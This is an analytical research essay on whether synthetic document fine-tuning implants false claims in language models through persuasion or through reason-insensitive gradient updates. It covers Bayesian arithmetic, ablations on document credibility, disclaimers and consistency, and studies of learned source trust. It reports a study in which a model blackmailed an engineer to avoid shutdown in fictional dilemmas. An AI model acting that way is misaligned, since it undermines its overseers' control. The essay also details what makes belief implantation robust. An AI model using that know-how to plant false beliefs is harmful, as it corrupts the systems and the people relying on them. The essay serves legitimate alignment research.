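The correlation of 0.6 between the model's belief before and after training partly reflects whatever the training left unchanged. If fine-tuning had done nothing, the model would have given the same answers afterwards, and its starting log-probabilities would have predicted them perfectly. The figure is also rough, because it comes from only 24 claims.

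The model's plausibility ratings were a poor guide to how robustly claims were implanted. If fine-tuning worked by having the model consider whether each claim was credible, we might expect those ratings to predict the result. How far the model already leaned towards the false answer seems to have mattered instead. This is weak evidence, since a ten-point scale is crude and models may be bad at reporting what they find plausible. But it suggests that the effect of fine-tuning depends on the model's prior leaning rather than its judgement of the claim.

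### A push that ignores reasons

Bayes' theorem describes how someone should combine what she already thought with new evidence. Let p be a claim and D the documents she has just read. Her new probabilities for p and for its negation should be

P(p | D) = P(D | p) P(p) / P(D)

P(not p | D) = P(D | not p) P(not p) / P(D)

If we divide the first line by the second, P(D) cancels, leaving the odds on p, which are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Taking natural logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

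ln [P(p | D) / P(not p | D)] = ln [P(p) / P(not p)] + ln [P(D | p) / P(D | not p)]

The log posterior odds equal the log prior odds plus the log likelihood ratio. The prior odds reflect how plausible the claim was before seeing the documents. The likelihood ratio reflects how much more likely these documents are if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that cakes bake best at 450°F, or odds of 1 to 9. She then reads about the experiment with 300 cakes, and thinks such a report is nine times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds become even, and her belief rises to 50 per cent. If she reads about the grandmother's ribbon instead, she might think that report only 1.2 times as likely, and her belief would rise to about 12 per cent. Her prior is the same in both cases, so the difference between the good argument and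 the bad one is entirely in the likelihood ratio.

(Purely logical arguments fit this scheme awkwardly, because an ideal Bayesian would already have worked out everything that followed from what she knew. The scheme works well enough for documents that mostly report evidence, as synthetic documents do.)

Suppose that a training run adds 4 to the log odds of each claim its documents assert, regardless of how well they argue for it, and that a longer run adds 8. The table shows the effect on four claims with different priors.

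| Belief before training | Log odds before | Belief after adding 4 | Belief after adding 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | −2.2 | 86% | 99.7% |
| 1% | −4.6 | 36% | 97% |
| 0.1% | −6.9 | 5% | 75% |

This process does not depend on reasons, but it reproduces the main findings. The same push that raises belief in a claim from 50 per cent to almost certain raises belief in another from 0.1 per cent to only about 5 per cent. Doubling the push hardly changes belief in the most plausible claim but greatly increases belief in the least plausible one, much as extra documents mainly increased belief in egregious claims.

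It may also explain why warning notices on the documents weakened belief only in egregious claims. The notices could have had an equal effect on all claims but a noticeable one only on egregious claims. If they reduced the push from 8 to 6 for every claim, belief in the 0.1 per cent claim would fall from 75 to 29 per cent, while belief in the 10 per cent claim would fall only from 99.7 to 98 per cent, which an experiment could easily miss. The result therefore doesn't establish that warnings have more effect when a model already finds a claim suspicious.

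The loss function used in real training gives a similar result, although the amount added to the log odds isn't fixed. In the simplest case, the model chooses between two words and training can adjust the log odds z of the trained word directly. The model gives that word a probability of q = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and the loss is −ln q. The gradient with respect to z is −(1 − q), so each step adds η(1 − q) to the log odds, where η is the learning rate. This increase is nearly η when q is 0.1 per cent, but only a tenth of η when q is 90 per cent.

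In this simple case, training pushes hardest on the words the model finds least likely. With small steps, however, an unlikely word never overtakes a likely one, because it must first reach the probability where the likely word started, and from there it follows the same path. By the time a word that started at 0.1 per cent reaches 50 per cent, one that started at 50 per cent and had the same amount of training is at about 87 per cent. The less plausible word ends up behind even though the calculation ignores whether the documents give good reasons. A real model's behaviour will be messier, because training adjusts weights that many claims share.

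Adding 4 to the log-odds of a claim raises belief by 48 points if it starts at 50 per cent and by 35 points if it starts at 1 per cent. Adding 8 raises it by 50 and 96 points respectively. Whether a less plausible claim "would have made the update weaker" can therefore depend on how long the training lasted, even if the training is insensitive to reasons. This is another reason to keep the claim fixed and vary only the arguments.

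### Weighing a claim against what one knows

This argument may seem to separate the prior from reasons, even though weighing a claim against everything else one knows is a large part of responding to reasons. A juror should find it easier to believe that a burglar left through the window than that he flew away, and we wouldn't accuse her of ignoring the evidence if she doubted that he flew.

The log-odds formula seems to support this reply, since a prior is the result of earlier evidence. Perhaps the model gives the inverse cube law a probability of 0.1 per cent because it learned from many sound physics books. If so, a result that depends on that probability depends indirectly on the reasons in those books.

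The reply is right that the findings on plausibility remove one objection to calling the updates persuasion, though they don't show that the updates were persuasion. If egregious claims had always implanted as quickly and firmly as plausible ones, it would seem that fine-tuning simply overwrote whatever the model thought before. That would be strong evidence against persuasion, because people who are open to persuasion judge what they read in light of what they already know.

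If a drug made people more inclined to believe whatever they heard in the next hour, a woman who had taken it might accept that her local shop now closes at six but still reject the claim that it has moved to the moon. Her knowledge of shops would explain the rejection, but the rejection wouldn't show that anyone had persuaded her about the closing time. To find out whether she accepted the closing time in response to reasons, we would need to know whether a bad reason would have worked as well.

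The reply also assumes that the model's prior came from reasons, which is close to the question at issue, because the model also acquired its prior through next-token training. If that training is sensitive to the quality of arguments, the prior may well reflect the good arguments in physics textbooks, but if it isn't, the prior may only reflect how often the inverse square law appeared in print. So we can't use the prior to settle whether this kind of training responds to reasons.

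There is better evidence that models weigh implanted claims against their knowledge when questioned than that they do so during training. The model trained on the inverse cube law had learned it well enough to use it, but found the error when asked for a critique. That law conflicts with much of the other physics the model knows, such as how planets orbit, and the documents probably leave much of it in place. A request for a critique may prompt the model to use that knowledge. An invented result for a vote in Kansas conflicts with much less, so the model has less knowledge to check it against.

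This would explain why implausible claims are less robust, and it may involve real sensitivity to reasons. But the model would then be responding to reasons when it rejects the claim, not when it acquires it. Similarly, someone who picks up a false rumour without thinking and later reasons her way out of it can respond to reasons, but that doesn't mean she was persuaded of the rumour in the first place.

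If a model weighed claims during training, better arguments should persuade it more. Two sets of documents could assert the inverse cube law equally often but differ in how they handle the obvious objection that planets would not keep to stable orbits. One set offers an ingenious explanation of why their orbits would be stable, and the other ignores the objection or answers it with nonsense. A reader who weighed the law against her knowledge of astronomy should find the first set more convincing. If the model did too, that would be much better evidence of persuasion than its greater readiness to believe a story about golf.

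Comparing two such sets, the D and D* of the argument-quality test, also removes the prior from the calculation. Both runs start from the same weights, so the log prior odds for p cancel when we subtract one result from the other:

log posterior odds after D − log posterior odds after D* = log likelihood ratio of D − log likelihood ratio of D*

When two sets of documents support the same claim and differ only in their arguments, a Bayesian reader starts from the same prior for both, so any difference in final belief is due to the documents. If fine-tuning raised belief regardless of the arguments, the two sets would produce no difference. Comparing plausible claims with egregious ones changes the prior and does little to isolate the effect of the arguments.

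## Does it matter how good or credible the training documents are?

To test whether arguments matter, researchers need to hold a claim fixed and vary the documents that support it. Slocum and colleagues did this in more than a dozen ablations, experiments that alter one part of a method to see its effect. They wanted to know what makes SDF work, not whether it persuades, so they mostly varied how credible, realistic or diverse the documents were. None of the ablations replaced good reasons with bad ones, but they show which features of a document affect the weight update, and which of them a fair comparison between D and D* has to match.

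### Seven revisions

In one group of ablations, the researchers had Anthropic's model Claude rewrite existing documents with a single feature in mind. Some revisions started from rough drafts, which contradicted the universe context in places, referred to it vaguely, and contained obvious signs of machine writing, such as a placeholder instead of a name. Others started from the finished corpus.

| Revision | Starting point | Effect on belief |
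|---|---|---|
| Remove conflicts with the universe context | Rough drafts | Large increase |
| State the content of the universe context more clearly and directly | Rough drafts | Large increase |
| Make the documents look more realistic | Rough drafts | Much smaller |
| Replace invented people and institutions with well-known real ones | Finished corpus | No difference |
| Replace them with believable invented ones | Finished corpus | No difference |
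| Remove all affiliations and marks of credibility | Finished corpus | No difference |
| Replace technical language with lay language | Finished corpus | Lower on some tests |

One full round of revision strengthened belief, and a second left it unchanged or slightly weaker. The first round doesn't seem to have worked by making the documents more realistic, which fits the low importance of realism. The researchers revised the documents partly to hide signs of machine writing, but Claude 4 Sonnet rated the revised versions as more likely to be synthetic, and the original Llama model's ratings hardly changed.

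### Names and credentials

In the report about the 300 cakes, the three changes to names would move the food scientist to a famous university, move her to a made-up one, or leave out where she worked, while the experiment stayed the same. Slocum and colleagues tried such changes because *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023) had suggested that training can teach a model to take in more from documents that look reliable. They found no difference between the three versions. Elsewhere they say more cautiously that there were no strong effects, so a weak effect remains possible.

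The names may have made no difference because belief in most claims is already high after 40,000 documents. Impressive credentials might have sped up the learning without changing the final level of belief. But belief could still change on the side-by-side comparison of the true and false worlds, where lay language lowered it, and the names made no difference there either.

We would expect both a careful judge of arguments and a learner that judges nothing to ignore credentials. In Petty and colleagues' experiment, strong and weak arguments affected the more involved students differently, so we know those students were weighing the arguments and not just ignoring the source. Slocum and colleagues didn't compare strong and weak arguments, so their models could have ignored names for either reason.

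SDF may also have made the invented authorities seem real to the model. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, studied how SDF changes which people and organisations a model treats as real. In Llama 3.3 70B, the model that Slocum and colleagues mainly used, the average probability that entities made up for the training documents were real rose from 38.5 to 94.8 per cent. So a model trained on thousands of documents that mention the "Oxford Financial Mathematics Institute" may treat it much like any other research institute.

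The effect also spread to names unrelated to the training. Qwen3-14B, a smaller model, gave the Tyrell Corporation from *Blade Runner* a 53 per cent chance of being real, up from 3 per cent. A short tag at the start of each document, which Slocum and colleagues also used, largely prevented this spread. The effect might explain why invented authorities did as well as real ones, but not why documents with no recognisable authorities did as well too.

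Sources do influence models in other circumstances. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models conflicting information in their prompts. The models preferred information attributed to institutions, such as governments and newspapers, over information attributed to individuals and social media. Repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse this preference.

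In the SDF training runs, all the synthetic documents supported the same claim, so the model saw the claim repeated many times and had no conflict between documents to resolve. Credentials might matter more in a corpus where well-known institutions disagreed with anonymous commenters.

A model may also rely more on a source that has been accurate. In *Taken out of context* (2023), researchers fine-tuned models on descriptions of invented chatbots, each attributed to "TechNews" or "BusinessNews", together with demonstrations of how the chatbots behaved. The models learned to answer according to whichever outlet's descriptions matched the demonstrations more often. An SDF corpus gives a model no comparable evidence that an invented institute is reliable. A model could have learned during pretraining that a famous university is reliable, but a famous name had no advantage in the ablations.

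Rewriting the finished corpus in lay language was the only change to it that lowered belief, and Slocum and colleagues can't say exactly why. The side-by-side comparison uses highly technical descriptions, which may be less familiar to a model trained on plain wording. The rewriting also altered the documents far more than changing names would, and often made them look generic.

The rewriting may also have weakened the arguments. The universe context for the Fibonacci claim states that orders cluster at retracement levels of 23.6, 38.2 and 61.8 per cent, which a sceptic could check against trading records. A plain version might state only that traders like certain prices. If the rewriting lost this kind of detail, it accidentally lowered argument quality, but it also changed too many other things for us to attribute the drop to weaker arguments.

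### Is inconsistency a bad argument?

Removing contradictions from the training documents made the model believe their claims much more. This effect looks more like sensitivity to reasons, since we also trust evidence less when its parts contradict one another, but next-token training would produce it even if the model were insensitive to coherence.

Suppose that a fraction f of the documents give the law of gravity as an inverse cube law and the rest give it as an inverse square law. If the model gives "cube" a probability of q and "square" the remainder wherever the exponent comes up, its average loss on that word is

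L(q) = −f ln q − (1 − f) ln(1 − q)

The loss is lowest where its derivative is zero:

−f/q + (1 − f)/(1 − q) = 0, so q = f

If 70 per cent of the documents have "cube", training pushes the model towards giving that word a probability of 70 per cent. Correcting the other 30 per cent to "cube" pushes the model towards certainty. The corrections strengthen the belief because the word appears more often, and the calculation would be the same even if every document were badly argued.

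A careful reader might also end up at 70 per cent, but some contradictions that this calculation leaves out would affect her confidence. Suppose every document about cakes recommends 450°F, but they disagree about whether the famous experiment used 300 cakes or 40, and whether the tasters were blindfolded. A learner that only tracked frequencies would become unsure about the number of cakes but stay sure about the temperature. The reader would start to wonder whether the experiment had happened, and her confidence in 450°F would fall too.

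Slocum and colleagues' revision doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, because a universe context contains both the main claim and the supporting details, and Claude corrected conflicts with either. If contradictions only in the details also weakened belief in the main claim, that would suggest the model was treating the documents as evidence. Until someone shows this, it is safer to treat inconsistency as a weaker training signal.

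Inconsistency between documents isn't quite a defect of argument. Two guidebooks can give different estimates of a mountain's height, each supported by a sensible argument, though someone who reads both has less reason to trust either figure. A contradiction within a single document is different, because it means that at least one of the document's premises is false.

Directness has a similar problem. A vague document might refer to Newton's remarkable discovery about distance without giving the law. A direct one states F = Gm₁m₂/r³, so the model has to predict the exponent. More direct documents therefore give the model more practice at producing the claim. Vague arguments are usually worse arguments too, but we can't tell from the ablation whether that matters. The ablation does show that D and D* have to be equally direct and consistent, as well as equal in length.

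### Variety and format

Slocum and colleagues also changed the number of distinct prompts they used to generate the corpus, while keeping its size at 40,000 documents. In the least varied corpus, every text was a paraphrase of the universe context. Variety made little difference to how the models answered direct questions about the claim, but it greatly improved their performance on tasks that involved the claim only indirectly.

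A paraphrase of the universe context repeats the whole argument and evidence for the claim, while a news article or textbook page might mention only one key fact. If belief depended mainly on how fully each text argued for the claim, the paraphrases should have done best on direct questions. They did only about as well as the varied documents. This is only weak evidence that how fully a text argues matters little, because belief on the direct questions may already have been near its maximum.

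Documents produced stronger belief than plain expository text, even with the same number of tokens in both corpora. The expository passages explained the claim without posing as an article, a report or any other kind of document. They tended to be short, so the researchers added more of them to match the token counts. Laying out an explanation as a newspaper article doesn't give it better reasons, so the documents' advantage probably comes from something else, such as the range of settings in which the claim appears.

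Invented conversations between a user and an assistant implanted claims as well as documents did, as long as the loss covered both the user's and the assistant's words. One published example is poorly reasoned. When a user asks for reading on professional baking, the assistant insists that 450°F is scientifically validated, names a textbook and two cookery schools, and calls the temperature "a precise thermal engineering approach to cake production". It promises a perfect dark crust but gives no evidence that this makes a better cake. Text like this can evidently help implant a claim, but without a set of well-argued chats for comparison, we can't tell whether better reasoning would have helped more.

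Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found that documents had a clearer advantage over chats in Anthropic's own models. They wanted to teach models the contents of Claude's constitution, which sets out the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have. They converted each set of documents into chats and trained separate models on the two versions. The models trained on documents did better on tests of factual recall and hallucination, even though the chats contained almost the same information. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the chats may partly teach a model that the assistant makes things up on this subject.

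### Documents labelled as false

A reader who believes a document is fake should learn almost nothing from it about its subject. Suppose she opens the report on the 300 cakes and learns from a note she trusts that someone invented the experiment to mislead her. Someone is about as likely to write such a fake whether or not cakes bake best at 450°F, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. If she gave the 450°F claim a 10 per cent chance before reading, she should still give it 10 per cent after thousands of such reports.

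Slocum and colleagues put notices of this kind at the top of every synthetic document. Besides the one-sentence warning described earlier, they tried a more conspicuous notice that labeled the document a fake from "Makebelievistan". The longest notice also summarized the universe context and identified which parts were false. With every version, belief fell noticeably only for egregious claims.

To test whether a model would read more critically in a conversation, the researchers trained models on chats with a warning at the start of either the user's message or the assistant's reply. Both warnings lowered belief in egregious claims, with a slightly larger effect in the user's message, but neither affected belief in plausible claims. The only change that prevented belief in all types of claim was an instruction, in chat training, to pretend that the claim was true.

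Of all the ablations, the one with the longest notice comes closest to the argument-quality test. The notice leaves the document's evidence unchanged but labels it as invented, so the document as a whole no longer gives a reader any reason to accept the claim. If we treat the original corpus as D and the labelled one as D*, the update would appear to fail the test on the plausible claims.

The disclaimer experiments are good evidence that training doesn't discount a text just because it comes with a warning, but they are weaker evidence about how training responds to the text's reasoning. A model could be little affected by warnings and still learn more from a good argument than from a bad one. The warnings may also have had an effect on the plausible claims that was hard to see because belief in those claims ended near certainty.

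A warning on a document applies only to that document, but a model might become more suspicious in general if it learned that researchers implant false claims this way. To test this, Slocum and colleagues took Wang and colleagues' blog post describing SDF, removed its references to the claims they planned to implant, and trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of it. They then implanted the claims in the usual way. In a separate experiment, they put the text of the post in the system prompts of models they had already fine-tuned. Neither the additional training nor the system prompts reduced belief in the implanted claims.

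A person who had read 40,000 versions of an article about planted documents would surely be wary of the next pile of papers. But she wouldn't know from the article which papers were planted, and she might reasonably trust any that looked genuine.

### Recognising a falsehood and learning it anyway

Slocum and colleagues asked the original Llama model to rate how realistic 40 training documents were. For most claims, it rated the documents as highly synthetic, often nearly as synthetic as documents that carried an explicit warning. It also identified the documents with warnings as false when asked, yet training on documents with or without warnings changed its beliefs.

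The researchers offer two possible explanations. The model may not use its ability to judge documents during training, or it may use it and take in the contents regardless. Their experiments don't distinguish between the two. A model that can judge a document when asked may not do so when its only task is to predict the next word, just as a proofreader checking commas may miss a bad argument she could otherwise easily spot.

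Training also led the fine-tuned models to rate the documents about their own implanted claims as more realistic than the original model had. For two of the more plausible subjects, the Kansas vote and the approval of Relyvrio, they rated the documents as more realistic than ordinary web text. Asking a fine-tuned model to judge the quality of its training documents would therefore be a poor test of persuasion.

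*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes a related gap in a newer model, Qwen3.6-27B. The researchers built sets of false answers that contradicted the model's beliefs to different degrees, and fine-tuned on each set. The fine-tuned model still gave the true answer a higher probability in multiple-choice questions. But the more wrong the answers it had trained on, the worse a truth probe was at telling answers of that kind from the truth. The model could still choose correctly even though it now represented the falsehood internally more like a fact.

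This doesn't fit well with Slocum and colleagues' finding that probes worked best on egregious claims. The difference may be partly because Slocum and colleagues trained models on long documents full of supporting detail, while the other group trained them on wrong answers.

Models show a similar gap when they read documents in a prompt instead of being trained on them. *The SMeL Test* (2025) gave models prompts containing documents from more and less reliable sources. In some tasks, it explicitly told them to ignore an unreliable source, such as a fan fiction site. Models recognised that sources were untrustworthy but still used them, though models trained to reason at length before answering generally did better. Recognising a bad source and disregarding it seem to be separate skills. A model that fails to disregard a source it recognises as bad, even with explicit instructions and time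 to think, may be even less likely to do so during training.

### Changing the reasons themselves

A limited search of research papers found no study that keeps a factual claim fixed and replaces the good arguments for it with fallacies, irrelevant evidence or bare assertion. It also found none that repeats the credibility ablations on newer models, so those results come mainly from Llama 3.3 70B.

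Recent work confirms that SDF still implants claims. Nutter and colleagues implanted five false claims in Qwen3-14B and measured an average belief of 93 out of 100. They also used SDF to change the behaviour of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 model with 284 billion weights. Sutradhar and Roger trained 25 models on one claim each and filtered the training documents for coherence and relevance. Neither group set out to compare good arguments with bad ones.

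Researchers have fine-tuned models on long written solutions, with reasoning of varying quality, to teach them to solve problems step by step. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) reports that models trained only on incorrect solutions reached 97.7 per cent of the performance of models trained on correct ones. Its explanation is that models learn from the solutions how to organise knowledge they already have.

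The earlier *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) found a limit to this tolerance. A model trained on solutions with 70 per cent of the digits corrupted scored 62 per cent on average, only 4.3 per cent below one trained on correct solutions. When every digit was corrupted, the score fell to 2.7 per cent.

These experiments show that fine-tuning can have nearly its full effect when most of the reasoning is faulty, and almost no useful effect when the text is nonsense throughout. A researcher who compared good arguments only with slightly flawed ones might therefore wrongly conclude that argument quality never matters. However, the experiments measure a skill, and a model can learn how a solution should proceed without believing that the solution's answer is right, so they don't show that bad arguments would implant a claim as well as good ones.

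Kutasov and colleagues made the closest thing to a direct comparison, though they measured behaviour instead of factual belief. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue its goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. It did so 22 per cent of the time. They then fine-tuned it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant faced similar dilemmas and never acted unethically, but the rate fell only to 15 per cent.

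To get better transcripts, the researchers gave the model that wrote them extra instructions, such as to be transparent and to respect established rules, then removed those instructions before training. The assistant behaved just as well in the new transcripts as in the old ones, but it was more likely to reason about its values. Training on the best set brought the rate down to about 3 per cent. When the researchers repeated some of the measurements with every set cut to 8,000 transcripts, they got similar results.

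Kutasov and colleagues conclude that examples of admirable reasoning work better than examples of good behaviour alone. Their results are good evidence that including reasons can make fine-tuning more effective. But they compared transcripts with more reasoning to transcripts with less, and the extra reasoning also gave the model more text about honesty and rules to learn from, much as direct reinforcement does for a factual claim. They did not include a third set of transcripts in which the assistant refuses just as firmly and talks about ethics for just as long, but reasons badly, for example by deciding against blackmail because the engineer's surname has an even number of letters.

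## How could the quality of an argument affect a weight update at all?

The loss formula treats a refusal to blackmail someone the same way whether the reason given is thoughtful or based on the spelling of his surname. If good arguments change a model more than bad ones, the difference has to come from something the formula does depend on. The gradient from a document depends on its words, the model's current weights, and whatever the model computes as it processes the text. The total update also depends on how that gradient combines with the gradients from other documents. Argument quality could affect the update at any of these points, but not every such effect would mean that the model was responding to reasons.

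### Gradients that add up

When a training program processes several documents at once, it averages their gradients, so a weight moves further when the documents push it in the same direction than when they push it in opposite directions and cancel out.

Suppose a toy model has two weights, u and v, both starting at zero. It assigns log odds of u + v to the claim that cakes bake best at 450°F, and log odds of v to a supporting premise, that high heat sets the crumb before it can dry out. Both depend on v because the model has already learned some connection between a cake's texture and the right oven temperature.

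The model initially gives both statements a probability of 50 per cent. With a learning rate of 0.4, a document that asserts a statement adds 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.2 to each weight the statement depends on, and a document that denies it subtracts 0.2. The table shows the result of one training step on two documents that assert the 450°F claim.

| What the documents add to the claim | u | v | Belief in 450°F |
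|---|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant remark about a grandmother's ribbon | 0.4 | 0.4 | 69% |
| One asserts the premise and the other denies it | 0.4 | 0.4 | 69% |
| Both assert the premise | 0.4 | 0.8 | 77% |
| Both state the claim a second time | 0.8 | 0.8 | 83% |

Here, a relevant premise strengthens the update and a contradiction about the premise removes that gain, even though no step in the calculation assesses an argument. The premise affects the claim only because the two share weights.

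Whether this would count as responding to reasons depends on why they share a weight. The model may have linked them because one is evidence for the other, or only because cookery writers often mention them together, in which case a popular fallacy would have the same effect. The last row is also a bad sign, because restating a conclusion adds no support for it, yet it moves the model most. Matching D and D* for mentions of p controls for the obvious cases, but a writer can restate a conclusion in words that a simple count would miss.

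Agreement between sources is also good evidence only when the sources are independent. Two neighbours who separately tell us they saw smoke are more convincing than one who tells us and another who repeats what she said. All 40,000 documents in an SDF corpus come from one universe context. A reader who knew this would give their agreement very little weight, but their gradients still add up.

Some evidence suggests that training favours coherent text whether or not it is true. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on maths problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In some training sets the errors were random. In others, a single false rule produced all the wrong solutions to each type of problem. Krestnikov then calculated the correct solution's share of the total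 probability a model gave to that solution and to every wrong solution the errors could have produced. A model that copied the frequencies in its training text would score 50 per cent.

A model with 86 million weights gave the correct solution 59.0 per cent when the alternative contained random errors, and 48.8 per cent when the alternative followed a consistent false rule (49.3 per cent when the solutions were equally long). The model therefore slightly favoured correct solutions over random errors, but not over a consistent false rule. Smaller models showed no preference for correct solutions on this corpus.

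Comparing the correct solution with just one wrong one can overstate this effect. If the errors take ten forms, a model that copies frequencies gives the correct solution a probability of 50 per cent and each wrong one 5 per cent, so it seems to prefer the truth in any such comparison. The same 86-million-weight model scored 87.4 per cent on a one-to-one comparison of this kind. Krestnikov withdrew two earlier experiments because their results depended on this artefact. They had seemed to show that models prefer whichever set of answers has the shorter description.

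In models with up to 3 billion weights, Krestnikov also made the errors follow a pattern that a model could learn from one visible digit. The correct solution's share then fell to about 44 per cent, though it still received more probability than the pattern's wrong solution. The truth did gain some advantage over one consistent rule that was constructed differently, and Krestnikov has no explanation for this.

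Krestnikov's models were small and trained on arithmetic and algebra, and he didn't measure gradients. But if the result carries over to arguments, a corpus that repeated one fallacy in every document would be as coherent as one that repeated one good argument. A corpus of thousands of unrelated fallacies might implant its claim less well only because the fallacies had nothing in common.

### Learning which text to trust

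A model could also learn from experience that some kinds of text are worth learning from. Krasheninnikov and colleagues reported the founding result in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, first released in 2023 and published in 2024. They fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, on facts about 4,000 famous people, replacing most of the names with random aliases.

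The training texts included definitions, which linked an alias to a person, as in "xyz Cleopatra", and questions and answers that used only the alias, as in "What did xyz do? Queen". Each definition began with one of two tags. The tags were random six-character strings, so the model couldn't have learned anything about them beforehand. Definitions with the reliable tag always fitted the answers, while those with the unreliable tag never did. For example, an unreliable definition might link an alias to Socrates when the answers about that alias were false of Socrates.

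The researchers trained the model in two stages. In the first, it saw the questions and definitions with either tag, so it could learn which tag was useful. In the second, it saw only correct definitions, for new aliases and new people, and the tags were the only hint of whether to rely on them. The researchers then asked it questions about the new aliases.

The model answered questions better when the definition had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant, and it appeared even though the model had learned to predict both kinds of definition about equally well, with nearly identical training losses. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training had changed how much the model would take in from later training.

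The gap grew as the tags more reliably indicated which definitions were correct, and disappeared when the tags were uninformative. It first became noticeable in models with about 1 billion weights and was larger in bigger ones, perhaps partly because bigger models know more about famous people. The gap shrank with larger batches and effectively vanished when the researchers put essentially all the data in one batch. Overall performance also fell with larger batches, so it isn't clear how much of the gap's shrinkage was due to batch size itself.

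#### Same loss, different uptake

It may seem odd that a model could learn two texts equally well but learn more from one of them. Let g_d be the gradient for a definition and g_q the gradient for a question about the same alias. After a small step on the definition, the loss on the question is approximately

L_q(w − ηg_d) ≈ L_q(w) − η g_q · g_d

The dot product g_q · g_d multiplies the matching entries of the two gradients and adds the results. It is large when the gradients point in similar directions. Suppose η is 0.1 and the definition's gradient is (1, 0). If the question's gradient is (0.6, 0.8), one step lowers the loss on the question by 0.06. If it is (0.1, 0.99), the same step lowers that loss by 0.01. The loss on the definition itself falls by 0.1 in both cases.

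Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that the first stage of training made the gradients of reliable definitions align more closely with those of their questions. They measured the gradients after that stage, before the model had trained on any of the new definitions, and found better alignment for the reliable tag. They suspect, but don't claim to have shown, that training on small batches favours weights for which different texts have similar gradients. This would fit the effect of batch size.

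Their other hypothesis, selective retrieval, is that the model stores definitions with different tags in slightly different places and learns to retrieve from the place that holds the reliable ones when it answers a question. If so, the model's activations might contain some trace of the tag when it answers. The researchers trained a probe to identify the tag from those activations, and the probe failed. They therefore think the model is unlikely to identify which tag a definition had, though it might still retrieve only from the reliable place without doing so. The two hypotheses are compatible, since better-aligned gradients could lead the model to store definitions where it will later retrieve them.

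One result doesn't fit well with describing this as trust. In the second stage, the researchers also used a third tag that the model had never seen. When they asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with this new tag than on those with the reliable one. They don't know why. When they combined the two stages into one, the model did better with the reliable tag. The model may mainly have learned to discount the unreliable tag, but this wouldn't explain why it learned more from definitions with an unfamiliar tag than from those with a tag that had always been right.

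#### Related work on learned trust

*Taken out of context* provides some support from a much larger model, GPT-3 with 175 billion weights. When one of the paper's two invented news outlets described 75 per cent of the chatbots correctly, the model gave that outlet's description 92 per cent of the time for chatbots it had never seen demonstrated. But the model only had to recall the description, and early attempts to test whether it would also act on the more reliable description were inconclusive.

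*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) offers another interpretation of these results as abduction, which means inferring the hypothesis that would best explain what one has observed. Here the hypothesis is that a source is reliable, which would explain why the answers keep agreeing with that source. On this view implicit meta-learning looks more like reasoning, but the reinterpretation adds no new measurement of the effect.

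There is also evidence that researchers can train a model to learn from text in a particular way. In *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?* (2025), researchers trained models so that one gradient step on a passage would let them answer questions about it, much as if the passage were in the prompt. The models learned to use the passage through the gradient step, rather than just to guess better. However, scores fell from 57.2 after one update to 39.6 after sixteen, and an SDF run takes thousands of updates.

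#### Why famous names made no difference in SDF

If models can learn to trust a random string, it is surprising that they learned no more from documents that named famous institutions than from others. Model size and batch size don't seem to explain this. Slocum and colleagues used a model 25 times as large as Pythia 2.8B and batches of 8 documents instead of 256, and both differences should have favoured implicit meta-learning.

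The tags were much clearer signals than names. They always came first, in the same form, and perfectly separated correct definitions from incorrect ones. The name of a famous university appears in research papers, but also in advertisements, novels and bad journalism, so a model may learn during pretraining that the name is a weak sign of whether the surrounding text is useful. The gap between the tags also shrank when the tags became less reliable.

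Trust also matters less in SDF. In the experiment with tags, the model saw only a definition and had to apply it to questions in a different form, about a person's birth or occupation. An SDF corpus gives the model practice in using the corpus's claim in many settings, whether or not the model trusts the authors. There is no direct evidence for any of these explanations.

#### Is trust a response to reasons?

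*Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) distinguishes between verification and testimony. We can verify a mathematical proof by inspecting it, so it doesn't matter who wrote it. When we can't check a claim ourselves, its source becomes relevant evidence. A model that learned more from a source with a good record would be responding to this kind of evidence.

Training with the reliable tag wouldn't make a model sensitive to arguments, but the model might come to treat good arguments as it treated the tag. Suppose claims that came with good arguments in pretraining were usually true, and so usually helped to predict other text. Training might then make the model learn more from well-argued documents, in which case its updates would pass the argument-quality test.

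Whether this would be persuasion depends on what the model had learned to detect. If it had learned that text with percentages, references and the word "therefore" tends to be useful, it would take in a fallacy with those features as readily as a sound argument. Krestnikov cites *Formality is Favored* (2024) for the finding that models faced with conflicting knowledge follow formality and surface quality, which is some reason to worry about this. If the model had instead learned to detect whether the premises supported the conclusion, it would be responding to something much more like a reason.

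### Learning a claim as part of a role

Slocum and colleagues found that a model can learn to assert a claim without believing it. They trained a model on invented chats that asserted the claim. In a system prompt at the start of each chat, they set out the universe context, stated that it was false, and told the model to pretend it was true. After training, they tested the model without this prompt.

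The training completely failed to implant even the plausible claims. The same kind of instruction had a weaker effect when the researchers put it at the top of synthetic documents. It prevented belief in egregious claims and substantially lowered belief as measured by a side-by-side comparison of the true and false worlds, but it didn't fully prevent implantation.

They think the gradient updates probably go to a "roleplay-like portion of the model's cognition" and leave its usual truthful character unchanged. The weaker effect in documents might mean that a model adopts a role less readily when it trains on text that isn't a conversation. They didn't look for such a portion of the model, so this remains a hypothesis.

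Part of the effect may arise because a model that follows instructions already asserts the false facts when a system prompt tells it to, which leaves it little to learn. If it gives the false answer a probability of 95 per cent with the prompt and 1 per cent without it, the push on its log odds is η(1 − 0.95) = 0.05η with the prompt and 0.99η without it. Training therefore changes the model about a twentieth as much with the prompt. Instructions to pretend would then work less well in documents, where a chat model is less used to obeying them.

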